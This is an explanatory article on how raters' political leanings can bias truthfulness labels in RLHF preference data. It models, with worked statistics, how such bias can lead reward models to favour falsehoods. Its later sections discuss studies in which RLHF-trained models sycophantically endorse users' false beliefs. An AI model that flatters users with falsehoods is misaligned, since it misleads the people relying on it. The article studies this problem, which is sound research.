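# How raters' politics affect truthfulness labels in AI preference data

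## What is a truthfulness label, and when does a rater's politics contaminate it?

A truthfulness label is a person's judgment that an answer from an AI system is accurate or honest. AI developers collect many of these judgments, mostly as part of preference data. Preference data records which of two or more answers to the same prompt a rater judged better, or the scores the rater gave them. Developers use this data to train the language models behind chatbots, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

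People tend to find a claim more believable when it suits their own political side, so a rater grading an answer about crime or taxes may mark a claim as accurate just because they like its politics. If enough raters with the same politics do this, the truthfulness labels will partly reflect political agreement, and a model trained on them may learn the same political lean.

### How a choice becomes a score

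OpenAI documented the labeling for InstructGPT, an older model, unusually well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired about 40 contractors, whom they chose with a screening test. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so a ranking of nine yields 36. The team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. They then trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

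Other developers collect comparisons differently. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, shows several interfaces, including an eight-point scale with no neutral middle (which Anthropic used for early versions of Claude), a public site where visitors can declare a tie, and a plain thumbs up or down. Almost everyone who trains on comparisons then reduces each one to a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, discarding how strongly the rater preferred the chosen answer and why.

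The formula that turns these pairs into scores dates from 1952 and carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,a) - r(x,b)]}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $a$ and $b$ are two answers to it. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", so the left side is the probability that a rater who sees the prompt prefers $a$ to $b$. The reward model's scores for the two answers are $r(x,a)$ and $r(x,b)$, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The fraction is the logistic function, which converts the gap between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to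 every score doesn't change it.

Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probability to the choices raters made. Ouyang and colleagues took $a$ as the chosen answer and $b$ as the rejected one in each pair, and minimized the average of $-\log P(a \succ b \mid x)$, which grows as the rejected answer's score rises relative to the chosen one's.

The formula has no term for truth or for the rater, so it treats a socialist's comparison and a libertarian's in the same way. Lambert points out that a single number has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, along with the rater's own psychology and culture.

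The truthfulness label is part of that number, though raters sometimes also record it separately. The InstructGPT contractors ticked a yes/no box for "hallucination", but the measure built on it concerned tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. Raters will rarely flag a false claim about immigration with a box like that. More often the label is only implied, because the contractors weighed truthfulness along with everything else when they ranked answers. They put helpfulness first when ranking the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations, so the answer that won a comparison was not always the one the contractor thought truer.

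### Truth, honesty and what a rater can see

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between "truthful" and "honest", which people use almost interchangeably in everyday speech. A truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, which one can check by comparing its statements with the world. An honest system avoids asserting anything it does not believe, so checking its honesty means comparing its statements with its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, makes the same distinction. It judges accuracy by comparing a model's answer with the facts, and defines lying as stating something other than what the model believes, with the intent that the listener accept it.

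Suppose a model's training text gave a country's unemployment rate as 4%, and the rate has since risen to 6%. If the model answers 4%, it is wrong but honest. It could also give the correct figure dishonestly, by answering 6% only because that pleases the user while the rest of its behavior fits a belief in 4%.

Catching the second case requires knowing what the model believes. Researchers can sometimes learn this by examining the model's internal workings. When they can't, honesty has no operational definition, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The InstructGPT team had already faced the same problem and measured truthfulness instead. A rater who sees only the text can't tell what the model believes either, so if a rating form includes a question about whether an answer is "honest", the rater can only guess.

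Truth is easier to check than belief, but raters can't observe it directly either. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024), which applies survey research to data labeling, describes four steps in answering a question. People work out what the question means, search their memory, combine what they find into a judgment, and fit the judgment to the options on the screen. Politics could affect any of these steps without the rater intending to cheat. The most obvious is the memory search, since the facts that come to mind about gun control, for example, are likely to be the ones the rater has heard most often. Looking things up helps, but the rater still has to decide which source to trust.

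The rater therefore labels perceived truth. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically. The best an evaluator can do in their model is reward answers that match the value the evaluator thinks most probable, given what the evaluator can observe. They prove that if evaluators make mistakes during training, and those mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every sufficiently capable system ends up giving the answers the evaluator believes. A political lean is a good candidate for such a pattern, much better than typing errors or fatigue. But the proof concerns idealized systems that find the best-scoring behavior under all conditions, so it doesn't show how closely a real chatbot's answers would match the evaluator's beliefs.

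### What counts as contamination

A claim is concordant if it favors the rater's own political side, and discordant if it favors the other side. A rater's politics contaminate a truthfulness label when, among claims that are all true or all false, the rater's chance of calling a claim true depends on whether it is concordant or discordant.

The words "at equal accuracy" matter because lopsided labels can be correct. If the left-leaning answers in a batch contain more mistakes than the right-leaning ones, a conservative rater can mark down more of them and still be labeling correctly. Strong political views do not contaminate a label by themselves, either.

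The definition needs a way to establish which side a claim favors, independently of whether it is true. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, used headlines that earlier readers had rated. Those readers were asked to assume that each headline was entirely accurate and rate, on a seven-point scale, how favorable it would be to Democrats or Republicans. The team dropped headlines near the middle of the scale and matched the rest to each participant's party leaning.

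One explanation for why the match affects the label is motivated reasoning, in which people protect beliefs they cherish. Another is that people judge new claims by what they already believe, and partisans start from different beliefs. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) lays out both. The definition doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because the reward model receives only the label, not the rater's motive. The difference matters more to anyone who wants to change how raters judge.

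*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard statistical approach that treats a label as the true value plus an error with three parts: the difficulty of the item, a stable tendency of the rater, and momentary noise. In its example, people sort claims into true, false and unverifiable. One rater, who lacks medical knowledge, gets a claim about vitamin D wrong on both attempts (a stable tendency) and a claim about Venus right once and wrong once (noise). The paper lists ideological bias among the stable tendencies. But the direction of a political bias depends on the claim, unlike a fixed offset. It raises a rater's labels for claims that fit their politics and lowers them for claims that conflict, and these effects can cancel over a mixed batch. Detecting the bias requires looking at rater and claim together.

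Checking whether raters agree will not reveal political contamination. Developers often treat agreement as the sign of good data, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on labeling quality and interviewed ten researchers who do such work. They warn that raters can agree because they share the same flawed assumption. A panel that leans one way politically could agree almost unanimously that a false claim is true.

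A difference between political groups, however, need not be contamination. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether labels reflect real preferences, discusses what psychologists call measurement non-invariance, where the same question measures different things in different groups. Its example is "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Suppose that conservatives took "honest" to mean blunt and liberals took it to mean careful about sources. The two groups would then score the same answers differently, whichever side the answers favored, and the remedy would be a clearer question.

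### Settled facts, disputed facts and value judgments

All of this assumes that someone can establish whether the claim is true. That isn't possible for many political claims, and the meaning of a disagreement between raters depends on the kind of claim.

Evolution is a settled fact. Evans and colleagues count a question as settled when the vast majority of those who investigate it thoroughly agree, even if a proper investigation takes years of training. They cite evolution and intelligent design as a case where powerful interests would like to influence the verdict although the evidence is not ambiguous. A rater who marks "humans evolved from earlier species" as false has made an error, and it remains one if half the panel makes it. (Evaluators can be wrong about supposedly settled matters too, which is why Evans and colleagues would still let an AI system voice a dissenting view with suitable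 caveats.)

The effect of minimum wage laws on unemployment is a disputed fact. The question has an answer in principle, but informed people confidently disagree about it, and neither side is making an obvious mistake. When raters split along party lines here, the cause may be bias or a fair reading of mixed evidence, and we can't tell which from the labels alone. Raters can fairly judge overconfidence, however. Evans and colleagues suggest faulting a flat statement that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but accepting a version that mentions the disagreement.

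Some disputes over labels arise because raters interpret the question differently. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of human feedback in Malaysia, gives the date of the country's independence as an example. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and the larger state of Malaysia was formed in 1963. Two raters could label the answer "1957" differently and both be right about the history.

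Malaysians also disagree about a question of values, whether the state should keep special privileges for the Bumiputera (the Malays and other indigenous groups) or treat all citizens alike. In a 2024 national youth survey that Chua and colleagues cite, 49% supported the privileges and 48% supported equal treatment. No further fact would show that either group is mistaken. Raters who prefer different answers are reporting their values, which preference data can legitimately contain. The developer still has to decide whose values count, but that is a different problem from an inaccurate label.

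Real answers mix the three. "The minimum wage should go up, because it raises pay without costing jobs" contains a value judgment and a disputed factual claim, and a rater who clicks "better" gives one label to both. Raw disagreement between raters is therefore a poor measure of contamination. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that raters disagree on over 30% of the examples in two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that pure labeling error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. These figures include every kind of disagreement, so we can't tell from them how much is political.

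Chua and colleagues assigned three of their 20 Malaysian participants to each prompt and let them accept as many answers as they liked. On 85 of 107 prompts, at least two answers each had the approval of two or more of the three participants. The study is small, and a high share is unsurprising because its prompts deliberately dealt with value-laden situations. Still, it shows how much variety in acceptable answers can be hidden when raters must choose a single winner.

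### Discernment and response bias

For settled facts, psychologists can measure contamination with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell true from false from how ready they are to say "true". The first quantity is discernment, the second response bias. Both come from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of true claims that a rater calls true. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of false claims that the rater calls true. Hubeny and colleagues use the standard formulas:

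$$d' = z(H) - z(FA) \qquad\qquad c = -0.5 \times \big[z(H) + z(FA)\big]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, $z(0.50)$ is 0, $z(0.80)$ is 0.842 and $z(0.20)$ is −0.842. Discernment, $d'$ ("d-prime"), is zero for a rater who calls false claims true as often as true ones, and it rises as the gap between those two rates grows. Response bias, $c$, is negative for a rater who readily calls claims true and positive for one who is reluctant to.

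A hypothetical rater calls 80% of true concordant claims and 40% of false concordant claims true. For discordant claims, the rater calls 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones true.

| Claims | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Discordant | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | +0.29 |

For the concordant row, $z(0.80)$ is 0.842 and $z(0.40)$ is −0.253. Their difference, $d'$, is 1.095, and minus half their sum, $c$, is −0.294. In the discordant row, the same two numbers appear with their signs reversed, so $d'$ is unchanged and $c$ changes sign. The rater tells truth from falsehood equally well for concordant and discordant claims but accepts concordant claims more readily. Hubeny and colleagues define political bias as this gap in $c$. Here it is 0.59, a little below the average of 0.66 that they found among 274 American Democrats and Republicans.

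An ordinary accuracy check would miss this bias. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the rater is right 70% of the time on both concordant and discordant claims. Across both rows, the rater labels 70% of true claims and 30% of false claims as true, which gives a $c$ of zero. An even-handed rater could have the same totals, but this one accepts false claims twice as often when they are concordant and rejects true claims twice as often when they are discordant.

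If the headlines favorable to Democrats happened to be more plausible than the others, a Democrat would seem biased for reasons unrelated to party. Hubeny and colleagues recruited equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and showed them all the same 80 headlines, with 20 in each of four groups: true pro-Democrat, false pro-Democrat, true pro-Republican and false pro-Republican. Every headline was concordant for about half the participants and discordant for the other half, so a difference in plausibility largely cancels across the sample.

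The method requires knowing whether each claim is true and what each rater's politics are. Each record that goes into the Bradley–Terry formula contains only a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer, so both pieces of information are missing.

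## How strongly do judgments of accuracy follow political agreement?

Experiments on news headlines provide both kinds of missing information, because the researchers know which headlines are true and ask participants about their politics. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 papers of this kind, some about political news and others about health, science and similar topics. In these papers, 194,438 participants in 40 countries judged the accuracy of 2,167 news items.

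People were fairly good at telling true news from false. On average, they rated true news 1.12 standard deviations higher than false news (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings). The papers yielded 303 estimates of this gap, and 298 were positive. For 22 papers, Pfänder and Altay also had every participant's ratings, and about 80% of participants rated true news higher than false news. So politically biased raters can usually still tell true from false to some degree, and their labels carry information about accuracy even where politics has shifted them.

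### What changes when a headline suits the rater

Fourteen of the papers, with 31 samples of participants, compared concordant and discordant headlines. Researchers typically pre-tested which party each headline favored, then matched that to each participant's self-reported politics.

Experimenters can't assign people to a party, so they vary whether the headlines agree with a participant's politics. Because each participant judges both kinds, someone who distrusts all news will give low ratings to both, and that habit can't create a gap between them.

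The measures $d'$ and $c$ require individual answers, and many papers report only averages. For their main analysis Pfänder and Altay used simpler measures. Discernment is the average rating of true news minus the average rating of false news. Skepticism is the difference between two errors: how far ratings of true news fall short of the top of the scale, minus how far ratings of false news rise above the bottom. Here is an example with invented ratings between 0 (false) and 1 (true):

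| Headlines | True news | False news | Discernment | Skepticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Discordant | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | +0.10 |

In the discordant row, the rating for true news is 0.40 below the top of the scale and the rating for false news is 0.30 above the bottom. Skepticism is the difference between these two gaps, 0.10. Discordant ratings are only 0.10 lower than concordant ones, but skepticism differs by 0.20 because the measure counts the drop once for true news and again for false news.

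In the real data, discernment differed by 0.08 standard deviations between concordant and discordant headlines. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.17, so there may be no difference. Skepticism was 0.78 standard deviations higher for discordant headlines (0.62 to 0.94).

The concordance effect is the rise in rated accuracy when a claim suits the rater's side and its truth stays the same. Halving the 0.78, for the reason the example shows, gives an estimate of about 0.39 standard deviations. That is about a third of the effect of a headline's truth, which was 1.12. The comparison is rough, partly because the 1.12 includes studies of nonpolitical news.

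Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are too skeptical of news they disagree with, rather than too gullible about news they like. They found that skepticism averaged 0.58 for headlines that conflicted with people's politics and −0.20 for headlines that matched them.

The claim about gullibility is the weaker part of that conclusion. The interval for concordant headlines, −0.42 to 0.01, only just includes zero, so some gullibility is quite possible. Where responses fall relative to zero also depends on the headline format and the response scale. People were more skeptical of headlines with pictures than of plain text, and more skeptical when they answered on four-point scales than when they answered yes or no. The gap between concordant and discordant headlines matters more for truthfulness labels, and it doesn't depend on where zero lies.

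Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, found a similar result in the raw data of 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgments. They estimated discernment and response bias in a single statistical model. Participants were readier to call a headline true the better it fitted their politics. The coefficient was 0.29, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.37, where a positive value means greater readiness to say "true", the reverse of the sign of $c$. The coefficient for discernment was 0.10, and its interval included zero.

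They found no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans in the size of this shift, although Democrats were better at telling true from false. The two meta-analyses probably share many experiments, so they don't count as independent confirmations, but the pattern does appear with both methods.

Choosing raters for their reasoning ability may not remove the bias. In the meta-analysis by Sultan and colleagues, people who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking had better discernment, but political fit shifted their response bias more than other people's. The team advises caution about the second finding because the effect is small and some large studies have failed to find it.

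### Haste and familiarity

Raters may rely more on their politics when they work quickly. A 2022 experiment by Sultan and colleagues tested this with 760 American Democrats and Republicans. Each judged 32 headlines, half of them true, and earned five pence for every correct answer. One group had six seconds per headline and the other had no time limit.

Time pressure lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6% but didn't make raters more partisan. The political shift in response bias was 0.21 without the time limit and almost the same with it, and political fit had no clear effect on discernment in either group. However, people in a pilot study typically took only 6.9 seconds without a time limit, so the experiment compared quick judgments with slightly quicker ones. A rater who spends ten minutes reading sources might behave differently.

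The figure of 0.21 is for a difference of two standard deviations in political fit, roughly the distance between a typical discordant headline and a typical concordant one. A participant with a 50% chance of calling the discordant headline true would have about a 58% chance of calling an equally plausible concordant one true. On the same scale, the truth of a headline had a coefficient of 1.44 in the group without a time limit. Political fit thus mattered about a seventh as much as truth, compared with a third in Pfänder and Altay's data.

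Familiarity may explain part of the difference. Participants were much more likely to believe headlines they remembered seeing (a coefficient of 1.50), and people presumably see more news that suits their own side. In the 2024 meta-analysis, Sultan and colleagues warn that familiarity could explain some or even all of the effect of political fit. They left familiarity out of their main model because only six of the studies had measured it. The 2022 experiment measured both, and political fit still had an effect after the team controlled for familiarity, so familiarity seems unlikely to explain all of it.

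The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Hubeny and colleagues found an average gap of 0.66 between concordant and discordant headlines, about three times the 0.21 measured on nearly the same scale.

### When paid workers judge politicians

Most participants in headline experiments react quickly, while annotators are more likely to have detailed instructions and to look things up. Researchers based mainly at the University of Udine came closer to annotators' working conditions by paying crowd workers, who do small tasks online, to check statements by politicians.

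La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro (2020), in *Crowdsourcing truthfulness*, found that workers' political background had a clear effect. Workers tended to trust content that matched their beliefs even when experts had marked it false. In the experiment, which La Barbera, Soprano and colleagues describe further in *Fact-Checking at Scale with Crowdsourcing*, ten American workers judged each of 120 statements by American politicians, taken from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Workers used either PolitiFact's six-level scale or a 100-level scale, and had to supply a web address as evidence. They were more lenient toward politicians of their own party.

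Workers were asked to cite evidence, and more than 70% of the sources they cited came from PolitiFact, whose verdicts also served as the correct answers. Politics had little chance to affect the answers of workers who copied those verdicts, so the experiment may have understated how lenient workers are when they judge for themselves.

*Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2021) reports that workers in two experiments were more tolerant of statements from their own party. The second experiment removed PolitiFact from the search results and added a three-level scale and statements that the Australian broadcaster ABC had fact-checked.

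The evidence became less clear when the group tested the idea more strictly. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), Soprano, Roitero and colleagues had American workers rate 180 statements, 120 from American politics and 60 from Australian politics. The set contained equal numbers from each country's two main parties at every level of truthfulness. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues reanalyzed those ratings and found a slight tendency for workers to overrate statements that fitted their politics. They then preregistered a new study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Soprano's doctoral thesis, *In Crowd Veritas* (2023), covers the same study.

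The new study reused the 180 statements with 302 American workers. For each rating, the team subtracted the experts' verdict from the worker's, so a positive error meant that the worker had been too generous. If workers favor their own side, the size of this error should depend on the combination of the worker's party and the speaker's party. The test for this interaction was not significant (F = 1.59, p = 0.112), and Draws and colleagues say they cannot conclude whether workers favored their own party. Workers were too generous overall, by 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1.

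| | La Barbera and colleagues (2020) | Draws and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | American, ten per statement | American, 302 in total |
| Statements | 120 American | 120 American and 60 Australian |
| Answer scale | 6 or 100 levels | 5 levels, merged into 3 for analysis |
| What workers rated | Truthfulness | Truthfulness and seven other qualities, such as precision and neutrality |
| Result by party | More lenient toward own party | No significant interaction |

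### Why the crowd-worker studies disagree

The conflict may come partly from the Australian statements, which made up a third of those in the later study. All the workers lived in the United States, so their own country can't explain the conflict. An American Democrat belongs to neither of Australia's main parties, so the Australian statements were neither concordant nor discordant in the usual sense. The interaction test covered all four parties at once, so these statements could have diluted an effect confined to the American ones. But this can't be the whole explanation, because workers in the second of the earlier experiments also rated Australian statements and still showed leniency.

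The scale may also have contributed. Workers in the later study answered from −2 to 2, and the team merged both positive answers into one category and both negative answers into another. This hid any case where a worker's politics changed a 1 into a 2. A 100-level scale preserves such small shifts, although La Barbera and colleagues found that workers tended to use a few extreme values instead of the full range.

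The team calculated that it needed at least 255 workers for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, and its sample met that minimum. However, only 27% of the workers, or about 80 people, were Republicans, and each worker judged just six American statements. Of the 2,742 people who took part, 75% abandoned the task and 14% failed a quality check. Those who stayed through several questionnaires and rated each statement on many qualities were unusually patient, and they may work more carefully than most people.

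Chance could also explain some of the earlier evidence. Draws and colleagues found the slight tendency in the 2021 ratings while looking through many characteristics of workers and statements, and a search like that turns up some patterns by accident. A preregistered test guards against this, so the non-significant result deserves weight. It makes a large party effect in this kind of task less likely, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

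All of these crowd-worker studies also used the speaker's party as a crude proxy for the politics of the statement. One of the 180 statements is Barack Obama's 2009 remark that washing your hands and covering your mouth when you cough greatly reduces the spread of flu. It counts as a Democratic statement, but a Republican has no obvious political reason to reject it. Headline experiments avoid this problem by asking people which party the content favors, so they should detect an effect of political agreement more easily, even if the effect is the same.

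Another result from the preregistered study suggests that workers' feelings did influence their labels. Workers also rated how much they liked each speaker, with an option for speakers they didn't know. The more they liked a speaker, the more they overrated the statement's truthfulness (a correlation of 0.25). Liking a politician depends partly on party, but it also varies within a party, as when a Republican dislikes a particular Republican senator. The correlation doesn't show which came first, however, and workers might have liked a speaker more because they thought the statement was true.

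### From headlines to chatbot answers

A headline usually makes one claim in one sentence, but a chatbot's answer about immigration may run to several paragraphs and include some claims that please conservatives and others that please liberals. The rater often has to compare it with a second answer as well. Participants in these experiments did not make that kind of judgment. The concordance effect might be weaker for a mixed answer because raters agree with some claims and disagree with others, or a single irritating sentence might lower their rating of the rest of the answer.

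Pfänder and Altay caution that asking people about accuracy may make them pay more attention to it than they would on social media. Annotators who judge truthfulness are also asked about accuracy, so in this respect the experiments resemble annotation more than ordinary reading. The concordance effect appeared even though the question directed participants' attention to accuracy.

The headlines in the concordance comparisons also had a clear political slant, while many questions people ask a chatbot, such as those about recipes or spreadsheets, have none. The estimates so far apply to the political part of a preference dataset, so the average effect over the whole dataset would be smaller.

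The findings are also limited by geography. In Pfänder and Altay's analysis, 34% of participants came from the United States and 54% from Europe, but only 6% from Asia and 2% from Africa. Sultan and colleagues' meta-analysis used only American data and left out independents. Its division into Democrats and Republicans may not carry over to countries with many parties, or to places where religion or region divides people more than party does.

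Raters may also judge another country's politics. The preregistered crowd-worker study provides a little evidence on this. Its American workers overrated statements from the Australian Labor Party by 0.51 on average, but those from Australia's Liberal Party by only 0.08. They treated statements from the two American parties about equally. The cause is unclear, but a lack of attachment to the Australian parties evidently didn't guarantee equal errors.

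How researchers choose false items may matter most. They usually take false items from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, and true ones from mainstream news. Fact-checkers choose which claims to investigate, so these items are not a random sample of false claims, and some may be easier to recognize than the errors in a fluent chatbot answer. Pfänder and Altay identified three papers, all American, in which researchers instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them. Participants and fact-checkers (or, in one case, the researchers) judged the headlines soon afterwards. Discernment was lower than in the pooled data, and participants erred more by believing false news than by doubting true news. If raters find the mistakes in chatbot answers similarly hard to spot, truth will affect their ratings less, and a concordance effect of the same size would make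 up a larger share of what the labels measure.

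## How does a rater's political lean pass from the label into the model?

The headline experiments asked people about one claim at a time, but most preference data record a choice between two answers. Although politics hardly changed discernment in those experiments, it can still affect the choice when the two answers favor opposite sides, because it raises a rater's opinion of one and lowers their opinion of the other. If both answers favor the same side, politics raises or lowers both equally and its effect cancels out.

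### Choosing between two answers

The hypothetical rater from earlier accepts concordant claims more readily than discordant ones. In signal detection theory, the evidence the rater perceives for each claim varies randomly around an average, and the rater answers "true" when it exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is zero and the random variation has a standard deviation of 1, the function $z$ converts each percentage of "true" answers into the average perceived evidence that would produce it.

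| Claim | Called true | Average perceived evidence |
|---|---|---|
| True, concordant | 80% | 0.84 |
| True, discordant | 60% | 0.25 |
| False, concordant | 40% | −0.25 |
| False, discordant | 20% | −0.84 |

A statement's perceived evidence is higher by 1.10 if the statement is true (the rater's $d'$) and by 0.59 if it matches the rater's politics (the political shift, $s$).

The same percentages could come from a rater who perceives equal evidence for both kinds of claim but requires less of it to call a concordant claim true. Experiments that ask about one claim at a time can't distinguish these explanations. If politics changed only how much evidence a rater requires, it would not affect comparisons, where the rater just picks the answer that seems truer. The calculations below therefore assume that politics changes the perceived evidence itself, which is plausible if facts that suit the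 rater's side come to mind more easily.

Now give the rater one true and one false answer, equally good in other respects, and suppose that the rater picks the one with more perceived evidence. The evidence for each answer varies independently, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$:

$$P(\text{picks the true answer}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average evidence for the true answer minus the average for the false one. The function $\Phi$ is the inverse of $z$ and converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion.

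| Pair of answers | Δ | Picks the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Truth concordant, falsehood discordant | d′ + s = 1.68 | 88% |
| Both favor the same side | d′ = 1.10 | 78% |
| Truth discordant, falsehood concordant | d′ − s = 0.51 | 64% |

The rater's discernment stays the same throughout, but they pick the false answer 36% of the time when it favors their political side and 12% of the time when it favors the other side. When both answers are true but favor opposite sides, the rater picks the one that favors their own side 66% of the time.

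### Turning choices into rewards

Suppose 80% of a rater panel leans left, 20% leans right, and every rater has the same discernment and political shift as in the example. The panel's choice rate is the average of its members' rates, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) sets out. When the truth favors the left and the falsehood favors the right, the panel picks the truth in 0.8 × 88.3% + 0.2 × 64.0% = 83.4% of comparisons. With the sides reversed, it does so in 0.2 × 88.3% + 0.8 × 64.0% = 68.9%.

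The Bradley–Terry formula fits a pair best when its predicted probability equals the share of raters who chose each answer. Solving the formula for the gap between the rewards gives the logarithm of the odds:

$$r(\text{true}) - r(\text{false}) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The gap is about 1.62 when $p$ = 0.834 and about 0.79 when $p$ = 0.689. The reward model scores the truth above the falsehood in both cases, but the gap is only half as large when the truth favors the panel's minority.

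Collecting more labels from the same panel doesn't remove its political lean. *Judging with Confidence* gives the variance of the estimated choice rate as $p(1-p)/m$, where $m$ is the number of labels, so four times as many labels halve the random error. But the estimate still converges on the panel's own average, here 68.9%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that, under its assumptions, a systematic bias from distressed raters remains after aggregation and enters the learned reward.

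The calculation used a normal curve for the rater's choice and a logistic curve for the reward. Both are standard for comparisons, and *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes methods with each. The mismatch doesn't matter for a single pair, because the reward gap can reproduce any choice rate exactly, but a real reward model has to fit many pairs, so it can't match every rate.

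*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) compares answers that endorse a user's false belief with answers that correct it, but the mathematics also applies to answers that favor different parties. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, one group of answers earns a higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of raters choosing it, averaged over all pairs with one answer from each group, are positive. A group can win most of the comparisons and still earn a lower average reward, because a few lopsided defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. If the choices don't fit the formula, the result still holds as long as the bias is large enough compared with the model's average error.

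### When the falsehood earns the higher reward

The example so far uses claims that raters judge fairly well. For harder claims, with a $d'$ of only 0.3, an even-handed rater would label about 56% correctly. If the political shift stays at 0.59, a rater picks a concordant truth over a discordant falsehood 74% of the time, but picks a discordant truth over a concordant falsehood only 42% of the time.

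For the 80/20 panel, truths favoring the majority win 67.2% of comparisons and have a reward gap of about 0.72. Truths favoring the minority win 48.2%, with a gap of about −0.07. In those comparisons, the reward model therefore scores the falsehood slightly higher, even though every rater on the panel can tell true from false better than chance.

A single rater prefers a concordant falsehood to a discordant truth whenever $s$ is larger than $d'$. For a panel in which the majority makes up a share $m$, the reward for minority-side truths reverses when

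$$m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'-s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + (1-m)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'+s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) < \frac{1}{2}$$

When $d'$ and $s$ are both small, this is close to a simpler rule:

$$d' < (2m-1)\,s$$

The factor $2m-1$ is the majority's lead over the minority, which is 0.6 in an 80/20 panel. A 50/50 panel has no lead, so it never rewards the falsehood while $d'$ is above zero. With a shift of 0.59, an 80/20 panel starts to reward the falsehood under the full condition when $d'$ falls below about 0.37.

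How often the reward reverses depends on which estimate of the shift is right. With the average of 0.66 that Hubeny and colleagues found, it would reverse for claims with a $d'$ below about 0.4. With the 0.21 from the 2022 experiment by Sultan and colleagues, it would reverse only for claims with a $d'$ below about 0.13, where raters do barely better than guessing.

Raters find some errors much harder to spot than others. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) paired corrections of 266 common misconceptions with persuasive answers that endorsed them. Crowd workers without internet access usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Each persuasive answer was the one a reward model scored highest among 4,096 generated versions, so these answers were probably more convincing than ordinary mistakes.

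### From the reward to the model's answers

Developers usually train the language model to get a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case that Shapira and colleagues analyze, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favors high rewards. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

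Suppose a model can give only two answers, one true and one false, and initially gives each half the time. The chance that it gives the false answer after training depends on the reward gap and on $\beta$:

| Claims | Truth favors | Reward gap | False answers, β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (d′ = 1.10) | Majority | 1.62 | 17% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| Easier (d′ = 1.10) | Minority | 0.79 | 31% | 8% | under 0.1% |
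| Hard (d′ = 0.3) | Majority | 0.72 | 33% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| Hard (d′ = 0.3) | Minority | −0.07 | 52% | 55% | 67% |

At $\beta$ = 1, the model makes errors as often as the panel did. Stronger training removes most errors on the easier claims, but unevenly. At $\beta$ = 3, errors against the minority's side are about eleven times as common as errors against the majority's, while in the labels they are less than twice as common. On hard claims where the truth favors the minority, stronger training makes the model less truthful.

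Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimization, which real training doesn't have. Their formula also implies that a model changes little if it almost never gave the false answer before training. They did find the predicted pattern in an experiment with factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of questions. When they picked the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement with the user rose with the number of candidates on those questions and fell on the rest.

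### From a few political questions to many

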